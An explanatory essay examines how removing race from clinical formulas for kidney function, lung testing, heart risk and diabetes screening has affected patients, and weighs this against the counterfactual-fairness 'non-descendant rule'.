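The national transplant network banned kidney function formulas that include race in July 2022. In January 2023, it began requiring hospitals to restore lost waiting time. According to SRTR (2024), the American transplant registry, a hospital has to document that a Black patient's estimate was above 20 with race but would have been 20 or below without it. The network then backdates the patient's waiting time to the date of that test. This is a simple counterfactual calculation that changes the patient's recorded race and leaves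 the blood result unchanged.

Khazanchi and colleagues studied the wait time modification policy in 181,314 transplant candidates. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had gained a median of 1.7 years by June 2025. Transplants for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, with no significant change for other candidates. Rates then declined slowly at the same pace in both groups, so Black candidates do not appear to have lost their relative gain.

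Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any credit. Some had no kidney diagnosis until their kidneys failed, and others could not document their earlier results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 104 of 274 eligible patients at one transplant centre lacked the necessary laboratory records. Patients who had poor access to care in the past may therefore have had the most trouble getting credit.

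### Lung function

In a common lung test, a patient blows into a machine that measures how much air they can breathe out and how fast. Doctors compare the result with a reference value for healthy people of the same age, sex and height. Until recently, the reference value also depended on the patient's race, and it was lower for Black patients.

Unlike the kidney equation, a lung function test measures the organ directly, and race affected only what counted as normal. If the healthy Black people whose results set the standard had breathed more polluted air, the standard would have been lower, and a patient with lungs damaged by pollution could seem normal. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* accepts that genetic ancestry contributes to differences in lung function, but notes that race is no substitute for ancestry and that environmental exposures matter too.

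In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended a single standard, a weighted average of the earlier race-specific ones. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that the switch moved 22.8% of Black patients to a more severe category and 19.3% of White patients to a less severe one. Very few moved in the opposite direction.

The race-specific and race-neutral standards differ over what to expect from healthy lungs, so a more accurate breathing test could not show which is right. Researchers can compare them by looking at what happens to patients later. In *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, Black patients whose results changed from normal to abnormal under the race-neutral standard had a similar course over time to Black patients whose results were abnormal under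 both. White patients whose results changed from abnormal to normal resembled those whose results were normal under both. These findings support the race-neutral standard, but they come from only one medical centre.

A diagnosis of reduced lung function can lead to specialist care, but it can also affect whether a surgeon will operate on the patient or an employer will hire them. The same reclassification could therefore benefit a Black patient who needs treatment and harm one who is applying for a physically demanding job.

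### Heart disease

The American Heart Association went further in 2023 with PREVENT, a set of equations for estimating a person's risk of cardiovascular disease. The 2013 equations it replaces used race. PREVENT drops race, keeps standard measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol, and adds kidney function and an optional index of deprivation in the patient's zip code. Most of these inputs are likely descendants of race, and the deprivation index is meant to capture social conditions. The Heart Association thus removed race but added more of its likely descendants, which is nearly the opposite of what the non-descendant rule requires.

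PREVENT seems to work well across groups. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* reports that PREVENT's developers used data from 3.2 million adults, 13% of them Black, and that a later test in more than 361,000 patients found good discrimination and calibration across racial and ethnic groups.

American cholesterol guidelines adopted PREVENT in 2026 and changed the risk thresholds at the same time. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* applied the old and new systems to 6,098 adults from a long-running study. The new system moved 16.4% to a lower risk category and 13.1% to a higher one. The share recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, fell from 55.2% to 50.4%. Of those who lost the recommendation, 4.9% had a heart attack, stroke or similar event over about ten years, not much below the 6.0% among all participants.

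We cannot tell how much of this was due to removing race, because the data, the other inputs and the thresholds all changed too. The study also calculated what the guideline would recommend, not what doctors prescribed.

### The case for using race in diabetes screening

Corbett-Davies and colleagues think that removing race can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In their diabetes screening example, a model can use age, body mass index (BMI) and race. Diabetes is more common in some racial groups, even among people of the same age and BMI. A model without race gives all patients of the same age and BMI the same risk estimate, which is too low for those in the higher-risk groups and too high for White patients.

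*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) estimates that if the model ignored race, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from. Some White patients would get a test that was not worth the trouble. Using race in this model directs more care to minority patients, whereas the race term in the kidney equation delayed their care. So whether a formula should include race can't depend only on whether using it sounds discriminatory.

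One reply is that race is only a crude stand-in for factors doctors have not measured, such as diet, stress, pollution or ancestry. A formula that uses race gives a wealthy Black patient and a poor one the same adjustment. A better formula would use the factors themselves, as PREVENT tries to do with its deprivation index. But that index is based on zip code, so it can't distinguish between people who live in the same area. Until better measurements are available, dropping race leaves the formula with less information about risk.

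Another reply is that race-based formulas can entrench unequal care. If doctors miss more cases in one group, a model that uses race can underestimate that group's risk and direct even less testing to it. This objection is strong when the model predicts recorded diagnoses, but weaker when researchers have tested everyone for the disease, because the group's measured risk then doesn't depend on who got tested.

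Later work by Goel and other colleagues suggests that whether a model includes race often matters less than either side assumes. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) confirms that predictions without race are badly calibrated, but finds that correcting them brings little benefit. A modest error changes the decision only for patients near the screening threshold, and for them screening and not screening are about equally good options.

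Suppose again that detecting diabetes is worth 50 times the cost of the test, so screening is worthwhile above a risk of 2%. An Asian patient has a true risk of 2.4%, but a model without race estimates it at 1.8%. The patient misses a test with an expected net value of 50 × 0.024 − 1 = 0.2 times its cost. A patient with a true risk of 10% would lose 20 times as much, but the model would have to underestimate their risk fivefold for them to miss the test.

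*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a much larger dataset of 477,558 patients. Predictions that left out ethnicity underestimated diabetes risk for Asian and Black patients. But the net benefit for Asian patients, which counts the cases found and subtracts a penalty for false alarms, was only about 0.3% lower.

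The same reasoning applies to the millions of people the new kidney equation reclassified. Many were close to a boundary between stages, so a different label may change little about their treatment. In *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*, for instance, the share of Black patients at a diabetes centre who could not take the drug metformin rose only from 8.02% to 8.36%. The argument fails for the transplant list, because a patient just above the threshold gets no waiting time.

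### Predicting cost instead of illness

Sometimes the problem is in the outcome a model predicts, not in its inputs. The model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019, which predicted the cost of care, is an example. Health systems used it to allocate resources, and *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* notes that it underestimated the needs of Black patients. Hospitals spend less on patients with worse access to care than on others who are equally ill.

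Suppose the same level of illness leads to $10,000 of spending a year in one group and $7,000 in another because the second group has less access to care. A model that predicted cost perfectly would rank patients in the second group as healthier than they are. Removing race would not help much if the model still used past spending or number of visits, which reflect the same difference in access.

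A developer could remove those inputs too and keep only direct measures of illness. The model would still estimate cost, whatever its inputs, so it would rank diseases by what hospitals usually spend on them, and a disease that mostly affects people with poor access to care would look less serious than it is. The non-descendant rule might leave only date of birth, which would remove the gap between patients of the same age but leave the model unable to identify the sick ones.

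Changing the target to include health worked much better, reducing bias by 84%. Counterfactual fairness would not have led a developer to this solution, because it restricts how predictions respond to race but doesn't address whether the outcome is worth predicting.

### Policies about race and the non-descendant rule

None of the policies behind these formulas adopts counterfactual fairness. The transplant network allows any kidney formula that has no race-based variable, even if race strongly affects its inputs. The Thoracic Society's recommendation and the guidelines that use PREVENT likewise address race itself and do not restrict its descendants.

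The non-descendant rule would have changed these formulas far more than dropping race did. If race affects kidney function, the rule would remove creatinine and cystatin C from the kidney equation, and all women of the same age would get the same estimate. It would also exclude the patient's own breathing test from the lung assessment, and remove blood pressure, cholesterol and kidney function from PREVENT.

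The accuracy lost by deleting race can still serve as a minimum for the accuracy that would be lost by restricting a model to non-descendants of race. The restricted model can use only some of the inputs available to a model that omits race alone, so it cannot be more accurate if both predict the same outcome in the same population and each is as accurate as its inputs allow. This minimum may be tiny, as in diabetes screening, and is a poor guide to the full loss, because these formulas kept the measurements that contain most of what a doctor knows about a patient's health.
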